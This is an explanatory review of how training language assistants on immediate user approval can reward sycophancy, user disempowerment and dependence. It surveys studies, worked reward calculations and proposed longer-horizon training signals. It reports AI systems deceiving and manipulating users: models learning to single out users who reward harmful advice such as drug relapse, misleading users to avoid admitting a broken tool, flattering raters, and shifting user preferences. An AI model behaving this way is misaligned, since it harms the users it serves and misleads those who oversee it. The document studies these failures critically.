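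Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported disempowerment. The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence, so if it favoured disempowering answers, they should become more common as N grows.

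When a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was used to select answers, the rate of disempowering ones hardly changed. The researchers compared it with one selector that avoided such answers whenever it could and another that always chose them. The standard model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, but it did not reliably prevent them either. This result is milder than the thumbs-up data would suggest. Because the prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, the test doesn't show how often the problem would arise in real training.

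An answer that supports disempowerment can differ only slightly from one that doesn't. In one invented conversation, a tired user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer, which the researchers present as supporting disempowerment, tells the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what seems more doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139.

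Opus 4.5 sometimes judged two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "you know best", and at other times for no apparent reason. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the true effect may therefore be smaller than the one they measured.

### Whether users simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that the approval ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. Anthropic's summary also attributes the problem largely to users giving up their own judgement and the assistant complying. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, some who depended on chatbots felt that handing over decisions helped them choose well. People who watched others do this were less positive, and some thought the users had stopped developing.

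Wanting to defer is not a fault. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. The user with the report wanted the kind of help a friend might give on a bad afternoon, and eating lunch is unlikely to go against anyone's values. Some of the flagged conversations must therefore be harmless. An assistant that answered every such request with a question would be tiresome.

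But the most common pattern in conversations about beliefs was the assistant endorsing what the user already thought, and a wish to defer doesn't explain that. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may sincerely want another opinion, but if the assistant always agrees, they only get their own back, so they aren't deferring to better judgement even if they think they are.

The explanation fits scripted messages better, since those users got what they asked for. But the users who regretted their messages had asked for them too, so a request doesn't establish that someone would still want the message on reflection. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews outside the conversation, which could help distinguish what people want in the moment from what they would want on reflection, and studies that follow people across many conversations.

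### Later studies of Claude conversations

All these rates come from one company's assistant, and most of the conversations used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations so that others could repeat the analysis, but no one appears to have directly replicated it with another provider yet.

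*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The Stanford researchers analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic and the same analysis tool. In 72% of the conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, but in only 13% of those with the highest stakes.

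This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a user can lead a conversation and still accept the assistant's verdict on their marriage. On a scale from 0 to 3, Shao and colleagues put the average stakes at 2.14 for legal and financial guidance, the highest of any topic, but only 1.19 for personal health and lifestyle, so the extra care that people take over contracts may not extend to private life. The check on the automated ratings was also small, covering ten conversations for each measure.

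Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their private lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. These figures can't be compared directly with the 8% that Sharma and colleagues found, which measures potential harm to the user rather than sycophancy.

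People pushed back on Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, more often than on other topics. Sharma and colleagues treat pushback as a sign that users are keeping their own judgement. But across all topics, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Some users who push back may be pressing the assistant until it agrees rather than thinking independently.

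About 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked instead.

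## Why training on immediate approval misses slow effects

People usually make the judgements that help to train assistants before anyone knows how the advice worked out. They compare two answers and pick one, or give an answer a thumbs-up. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with disempowerment potential. Developers turn these reactions into a numerical reward for training, so effects on the user that appear only later can't influence that reward.

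### How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

Suppose a student asks for help with an equation, and a rater compares two replies, a full solution and a hint. Raters will disagree about which is better, so the developer needs a way to turn many separate choices into one score for each reply. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. A reply with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths have to be positive, so developers usually write each one as e^r, where the score r can be any number. The formula then becomes:

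P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. If reply A leads by 0.2, about 55% of raters should prefer it, and if it leads by 2, about 88% should. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change these percentages.

The preference model is a language model adapted to output such a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. For each comparison, developers calculate an error of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's. They adjust the model to minimise the average error. The finished model can score replies that no human has rated.

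Next, the developer trains the assistant to maximise this quantity:

average score − β × (change from the starting model)

The second term measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different replies have moved from where they began, and β sets the penalty for moving. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

This step can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the assistant. In an invented example, the assistant starts out equally likely to give the solution or the hint, the solution scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. After ideal training, the assistant gives the solution 88% of the time, or e² (about 7.4) times as often as the hint, although only 55% of raters preferred the solution.

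Training can amplify raters' biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where raters favour replies that agree with a user's false belief. If agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, even gentle optimisation makes agreement more common. Stronger optimisation depends more on the few highest-scoring replies, so it can make agreement less common instead. The effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there is little agreement to amplify. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a preference model can learn its raters' biases and training can then amplify them.

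### What a rater's choice leaves out

A comparison records a prompt, two replies and a choice, all before anyone can know whether a student will solve the next equation alone, whether someone will regret sending the message the assistant wrote, or whether a user's values will have changed months later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training in which the assistant replies to a prompt, the preference model gives a reward, and the episode ends. The prompt can include a long earlier conversation, but the reward doesn't account for anything that happens after the reply.

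Raters can try to predict later effects. A maths teacher might choose the hint because students learn more from working things out, and a developer could tell all its raters to do the same. But people can misjudge these effects even in themselves, as the Turkish students who used GPT Base did. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what people prefer now.

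An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. The full answer scores 0.2 higher than the hint, but it lowers the student's chance of success by 0.02 (two percentage points) on every later task they do alone. Later tasks count for less than the present one. Each is worth a fraction γ of the task before it, so the total cost of the full answer is:

0.02 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.02 × γ / (1 − γ)

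The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for ideal training, again with β = 0.1 and an assistant that starts out giving answers and hints equally often.

| What the reward counts | Later cost of the answer | Answer's net lead over the hint | How often the trained assistant gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This reply only | 0 | +0.20 | 88% |
| Later tasks too, γ = 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.02 | 55% |
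| Later tasks too, γ = 0.95 | 0.38 | −0.18 | 14% |

The answer scores higher at γ = 0.9 and the hint scores higher at γ = 0.95, with the two equal at about 0.91, so a modest change in the weight given to the future reverses the result. A one-turn label counts no later harm, so the answer would score higher even if it harmed every later task ten times as much.

The example generously assumes that a point of preference score is worth the same as a point of success, and that the loss never fades. Preference scores come from choices between replies and have no natural conversion to other measures. If the loss halved with each later task, the total loss at γ = 0.95 would be under 0.04, and the full answer would be clearly better. Researchers don't yet know how long real losses last, and the results from the Norwegian doctors leave open the possibility that some fade.

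Developers rarely observe how users do on later tasks, so they can't simply include those results in the reward. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this a credit-assignment problem. A student's exam result in June depends on teachers, sleep and hundreds of conversations, so it is weak evidence about one reply in March. Immediate ratings are plentiful and tied to specific replies, so training tends to follow them. Some researchers have tried to build signals that capture longer-term effects, but doing so creates another difficulty.

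### When an assistant can change the preferences it is scored by

The worked example assumes that the student's standards stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, an action's score depends on the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

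One of their examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

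In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea, and he scores the first theory −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total is positive by the third step, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions over three or more steps will convert him, without needing any intent to do so.

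The obvious response is to specify which of a person's preferences should count, but each choice can fail.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Changing the person can pay off, as it does with Bob |
| Those the person started with | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards, as Alice does |
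| Only the reaction to the next action | The system ignores costs that come later |

Serving only a user's starting preferences can be risky, even when the user has a long-term goal, like the woman who wanted to finish a novel. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

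They also show that there is no safe length of time to optimise over. A short horizon leaves less opportunity to change people and less time to benefit from changing them, but it also hides delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but gradually destroys the reader's trust. A long horizon takes the lost trust into account but makes slow persuasion worthwhile. In the equation example, raising γ could make the hint the higher-scoring response. It could also reward an assistant for convincing the student that algebra doesn't matter, if a student with lower standards would be easier to please for years.

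With one-turn ratings, an assistant still has an incentive to influence people, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues point out that flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information can win raters over.

The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's standards, as without the system. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing. The analysis is theoretical, and the researchers chose the scores to make each conflict visible. It shows that an objective can reward changing people, but not how often assistants find and use opportunities to do so.

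A milder version of the problem could arise without persuasion. Liu and colleagues suggest that each task people hand over makes the next one feel harder to do alone. If they are right, students who are used to full solutions will rate hints lower than they once did. The solution's lead of 0.2 will then grow in new ratings, partly because earlier training produced so many solutions.

### Training on users' own reactions

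Paid raters at least judge conversations they took no part in. Training on users' own reactions is cheaper and reflects what users want, but the reward then comes from the people the assistant is influencing.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this. It repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved if it supported them. Despite earlier safety training, the models learned within a few rounds to encourage these users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

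Common safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added safety data until it made up as much as three-quarters of the training set, with little effect. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a travel-booking setting with a broken booking tool, this filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming to have booked a trip, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change because the models still behaved well with most people.

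Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons real users might reward bad advice, because people may approve of it before the harm appears. But the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and the models were weak by current standards. The study shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward harmful advice, but not how many such people exist or whether a commercial assistant would do the same.

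Later work with real users found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart emoji. About one reply in a thousand did. They added the model's predictions to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on the public, each with at least a million prompts.

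| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The versions trained on hearts also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. These versions' replies ended with about half as many questions. Some of the missing questions were probably routine offers of more help, but others gave users a chance to say what they thought. When one user said their day was going badly, the reply predicted to earn a heart offered reassurance and a list of resources instead of ending with a question about what was on their mind.

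Han and colleagues did not report such manipulation in the simulations, but they mainly looked at tone, hearts, helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. Use in the second week is a longer-term measure than approval of one reply, but people can return without benefiting, as shown by Kirk's participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less.

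Meta's later work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger relied less on raw reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users' signals were too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they mostly had trained annotators rank replies by how engaging they were. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. They also tested each new version on the public for seven days. In one case, a preference model favoured the new version in more than 70% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for an imperfect score, and set an upper limit on how strongly the preference model should favour a new version.

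Public testing therefore revealed a case in which the reward no longer matched what the company wanted. But the company wanted engagement and measured it over a week for each version, so a character that slowly displaced someone's friends could score very well.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

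OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published principles, and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

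The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

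The episode is better evidence than the simulations that rewarding approval can make a widely used assistant worse. It doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The effect was also fast, and the flattery was obvious enough for the company to act after two days of monitoring. If an update had made users slightly worse at writing their own letters, neither two days of monitoring nor a test of whether users liked the update would have detected it.

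### The argument about alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that current training assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. In their view, this assumption fails because an assistant's benefits appear at once, in a form people can rate, while many of its harms build up through repeated use.

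They describe this mismatch in four parts of well-being. An assistant reduces mental effort right away, but people who rely on it may stop practising the skills they need to supervise it. It offers advice and company, but can make other people seem more tiring. It relieves distress, but users may come to depend on it for comfort. It gives people confidence and a private place to explore who they are, but those who consult it instead of reflecting may gradually lose trust in their own intuition. In each case, developers can see the benefit in higher ratings, but little or none of the harm.

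Denton and colleagues also draw a lesson from recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see. Platforms first optimised for clicks and likes, then found that these often didn't match users' longer-term interests and began to optimise for "long-term value". But they usually measured that value by whether people kept using the platform, which can reward the habits that worry critics. Training an assistant to keep users loyal would repeat the mistake over a longer period.

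The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on skills and relationships comes from studies already described, including those by Liu, Shen and Tamkin, Ehsan, Cheng and Ibrahim, so it does not independently confirm them. These studies also rarely test whether the way an AI is trained contributes to the effects they find. Students can learn less from any tool that gives them the answer, whether its developer trained it on ratings or wrote the answers by hand. The polyp software raised concerns about deskilling, although nobody trained it to please doctors in conversation.

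Denton and colleagues claim that training can enable or worsen the harm, though they accept that it is not the only cause. The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, where raters' preferences, the mathematics and the GPT-4o episode all support the claim. For lost skills, the argument is plausible but less direct. A good test would train two otherwise identical assistants, one on immediate ratings and one on users' later unassisted performance, and compare their users after several months.

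### Whether written principles and checkable tasks solve the problem

One reply to Denton and colleagues is that developers no longer train assistants on approval alone. OpenAI's account of its rewards supports this, as does the mild result Sharma and colleagues got when they tested a standard preference model. Developers also write principles and have models judge answers against them. These principles can address slow effects directly, for example with a rule against encouraging unhealthy dependence.

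Using written principles in training weakens the claim that training rewards only what users like. Denton and colleagues argue that such methods still generally judge outputs in isolation. When a model applies a rule against dependence to one reply, that reply doesn't show whether the user will ask the same thing tomorrow or whether that would be bad for them. Such judgements can also be inconsistent, as they sometimes were in the test by Sharma and colleagues. Other rewards can also outweigh the principles. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

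For checkable tasks, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a program can run tests on a piece of code and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours undesirable answers, the fault is in how someone specified the check. Rewards of this kind protect well against an assistant that agrees with a user's wrong answer to an equation.

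Automatically checking the final result gives no protection against lost practice, and could make the problem worse. In the worked example, raters preferred the full solution to the hint by a small margin, but an automatic check would give the solution top marks and the hint none every time, because a hint doesn't solve the equation. To reward the hint, the developer would have to test what the student can do afterwards as well as checking the reply.

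### Where immediate approval is a fair guide

The other reply is that people's immediate judgement is good enough for much everyday work. Anderson and colleagues criticise current training, but accept that it works well when people can judge success straight away, such as whether an answer followed instructions or produced working code. Someone who asks for a table in alphabetical order can see whether it is in order. If they have no reason to practise sorting tables, the full answer does them no later harm, so it is the better choice at any value of γ. Sharma and colleagues found a low rate of disempowerment potential in conversations about software, which fits this view.

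Anderson and colleagues think approval becomes a poor guide when people ask an assistant about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, because what they want to hear often differs from what would help them. Users can't see whether leaving a partner was wise the way they can see whether a program runs.

The distinction between technical and personal questions doesn't quite match the evidence, though. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers with an assistant finished their technical work but learned less than those without one. A rating of the finished code would not have shown this. Some personal requests, such as choosing a restaurant for a birthday, have little effect beyond the evening.

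Approval is a fair guide when the user can judge the result and needs nothing else from the task. Whether they need anything else depends on the person as well as the subject. An experienced programmer fixing a script she will use once and a trainee learning the same language can send the same request, get the same code and both give it a thumbs-up. Getting the code this way may do the programmer no harm but keep the trainee from learning a skill they will need next month, and the developer can't tell the difference from their ratings.

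## Training signals that look further ahead

A developer can't tell the experienced programmer from the trainee without evidence of what happens to users after they get a reply. Researchers have tried simulating the consequences of advice, asking people to rate it again days later, and testing what students can do alone. Another method trains the assistant to stop writing where the user's next step becomes hard to predict, and uses no data on outcomes.

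### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a store's chatbot which one to buy. If the chatbot wrongly says that a cheap model has 8K, the shopper may leave happy and rate the chat highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, moved the rating to after the purchase. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works like this:

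1. The chatbot talks to a simulated shopper who has a requirement but can't see the products' features.
2. The shopper buys one of three products, or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out whether the television has 8K.
4. A simulated judge compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

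A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and the judge and simulated the outcomes. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices that the judge made before learning the outcome.

An immediate rating depends partly on how the rater expects things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. The new method simulates the outcome, and the simulation need not include the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer helps. A poor simulation can still reinforce the wrong behaviour, but praising a product doesn't make it perform better in the simulation.

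Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows:

largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

R is the gap between the best and worst result in a single step, and γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, a rater who sees no later steps could misjudge the difference between two assistants by up to 9R. Seeing 20 later steps cuts this to 1.1R, and seeing 50 cuts it to 0.05R. The formula assumes the later steps shown to the rater are accurate and the person's preferences stay the same.

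Shoppers scored −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, they scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. In simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate choices received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers scored −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the shoppers scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, so in this setting hindsight training kept most of its benefit even with a weak simulator.

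The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one of two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings would therefore have given the developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

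A simulated judge supplied the immediate choices too, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters would train a chatbot to mislead people this badly. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because a product table lists whether a television has 8K. A simulator for personal advice would have to predict whether someone will be glad they left their partner. To reward a hint over a full solution, it would have to predict how each would affect what a student can do next week. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptable simulations.

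Asking people to rate an assistant in hindsight also doesn't solve the problem that Carroll and colleagues raised, because an assistant can change the preferences people use to judge the outcome. Alice, who ended up happy with the fast food she had once asked her assistant to refuse, would have rated the assistant well in hindsight.

### Asking people again after they have acted

Developers could also wait for real consequences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation twice, first after they talk to an assistant about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. BITE then checks the emails they open in Gmail for one on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking. When it finds one, it shows them the conversation again and asks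 whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those, with an average drop of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed 54 times, but a third of those changes were upward. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, though with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.068). The researchers tested five such measures, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time, so the fall in trust is only suggestive.

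The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their accuracy rating after reading several research papers. Neither could have included what they learned in an immediate rating. But one participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of the assistant's flattery, so BITE may have caused some of the loss of trust it recorded.

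Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings or decide which rating should count when two conflict. Collecting such data at scale would also raise privacy concerns. BITE stores people's browsing history on their own computers and asks permission each time before sharing the relevant part, but three of the eight participants still wanted finer control.

Delayed ratings can only capture harms that people notice. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, but nobody tested what the participants had learned. The Turkish students who didn't realise they had learned less would probably not have corrected their ratings two days later, and neither would people whose values had shifted without their noticing.

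### Stopping where the user's choice begins

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoid outcomes and ratings altogether. They want an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The standard definition is:

empowerment = the maximum of I(next n actions; state after n steps), given the current state

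The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. Someone in a room with ten doors to different places has more empowerment than someone in a room with one door. If all ten doors open onto the same corridor, the extra doors add no empowerment.

This quantity is hard to calculate for a long text, so the researchers use a simpler one, the mutual information between the next word a person writes and the text that follows. This mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the next word, which measures how unpredictable the word is. When a programmer's next word is easy to guess, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant might as well type it.

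To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that followed, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers keep the longest stretch whose total probability is above 2^(−η), and train the assistant to write that stretch and stop. The value of η sets how much uncertainty they allow.

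Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.50. Their running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and then 0.45. At η = 0.32, the value the researchers used in simulations, the product must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method doesn't need to infer the programmer's goal, because finishing the obvious part brings them sooner to their next decision whatever they are building. The model that estimated the probabilities did not see the programming problem. An assistant that guesses the goal may guess wrong and write a long block of code that the programmer then has to fix.

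Eighteen people tried the assistant on a Python problem for 15 minutes. They spent another 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model, which could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which version was in use.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would prefer to use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
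| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the trained assistant interrupted less without supplying more accepted suggestions. People may have preferred it just because its suggestions were half as long. In this study Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.06, so the preferred assistant was not limited to near-certain text.

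In simulations, where another model played the programmer, the success rate was nearly three times as high as with an assistant trained on stretches chosen without regard to predictability. But with real people, the researchers measured preference, acceptance and deletion, which are also immediate reactions. They did not test whether programmers wrote better code alone afterwards. They also used only competition problems, and a model had written the programs in the training data.

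People should sometimes do predictable work themselves. A simple loop is easy for the model to predict, but a beginner may need to write fifty of them. Predictable requests can also matter a great deal. After the novelist has asked for an excuse sixty times, the sixty-first request is easy to predict, but an assistant that supplied the excuse would help her postpone the book again. Conversely, the name a programmer gives a variable can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. The method therefore identifies where a user has a choice, but not how much the choice matters.

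### Rewarding progress in learning

The most direct evidence of how an assistant affects users' skills is a test they take without it. Chung, Zhang and colleagues used such a test to evaluate a tutoring system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty for the other half.

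The students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without digital devices. Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

The algorithm used reinforcement learning, in which software chooses actions to earn a reward, but the reward was not the exam score. Chung and colleagues modelled each student by the number of serious attempts they would need to solve a typical problem. After each problem, the model predicts:

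new number of attempts = m + (old number − m) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here m is the number of attempts the student would eventually need, τ is how fast they learn, and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). For a student who now needs four attempts, with m = 1 and τ = 0.2, the model predicts that an easy problem will lower the number to 3.36 and a very hard one to 2.30.

The software has to estimate these values for each student. A language model counts serious attempts, ignoring changes such as corrected typos, and the algorithm updates its estimates after every problem. It then simulates up to ten problems ahead and picks the difficulty with the highest expected reward. A problem earns a full point if its difficulty suits the student's estimated skill, and a quarter of a point less for each level it is off.

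The researchers matched difficulty to skill by hand, using a pilot study and research on teaching. They considered rewarding mastery, but thought this would ignore whether students stayed engaged. They used the exam to check the method once, at the end.

The chatbot was also not trained with reinforcement learning. Chung and colleagues separately randomized its teaching instructions and found no meaningful effect on exam scores. In this trial, the choice of problems mattered more than the style of conversation about them. But every version of the chatbot held back answers, so the trial did not test one that gives them freely.

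Other researchers do train the tutor's replies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews methods that reward a tutor for improving a simulated student's results, or simply for withholding answers. It identifies a trade-off between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards are easy for a model to learn from, but the model can also exploit them. For example, a tutor rewarded for never giving the answer could score well without helping the student. Delayed rewards are closer to real learning, but they are noisy and depend on the simulator.

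### Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

Anderson and colleagues call the difficulty of working out which reply contributed to a later result credit assignment. The Taipei course illustrates this difficulty. It had ten modules, usually with 15 problems each, so the algorithm made about 150 choices per student. If each choice contributed equally to the gain of 0.15 standard deviations, each added 0.001 standard deviations.

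As a rule of thumb, a trial needs 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is about 700 per group for the whole course, nearly twice as many as Chung and colleagues had, and 16 million per group for one choice. Training algorithms can learn from many choices at once, so they don't need a separate trial for each, but they still have to detect very small effects among much larger differences between students.

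A personal assistant poses a harder problem because most users never take an exam and many other things affect their lives. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are difficult to run on a large scale. The results of such studies tend to arrive after a model is finished and rarely influence what developers train the next one to do.

Developers therefore usually need a substitute that is available sooner, such as a simulated outcome, a second rating or a well-matched problem. How well the method works depends on how closely the substitute tracks the real benefit, and someone has to check this against later results. Chung and colleagues used the exam for this check. For relationships and life decisions, it is much less clear what to check against.

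### Retention as a false measure of long-term value

Recommender systems show what can happen without such a check. As mentioned earlier, platforms often judged long-term value by whether users stayed.

An invented example shows how a longer horizon can make matters worse. One assistant teaches a student so well that she returns for help with only 20% of later tasks. Another always gives her the answer, and she returns for help with 90% of them. The developer counts each return as one point, and γ again sets the weight of later tasks.

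| | Assistant that teaches | Assistant that gives answers | Lead for giving answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| γ = 0.95 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 13.3 |

Giving more weight to the future doubles the advantage of keeping the student dependent. Real students might abandon an assistant that taught them nothing, but many would notice too late or never.

According to Denton and colleagues, retention measures often fail to reduce harms such as addiction and weaker relationships, and can make them worse. Some platforms have tried asking users directly about their well-being, but nobody has found an agreed way to measure and optimise it.

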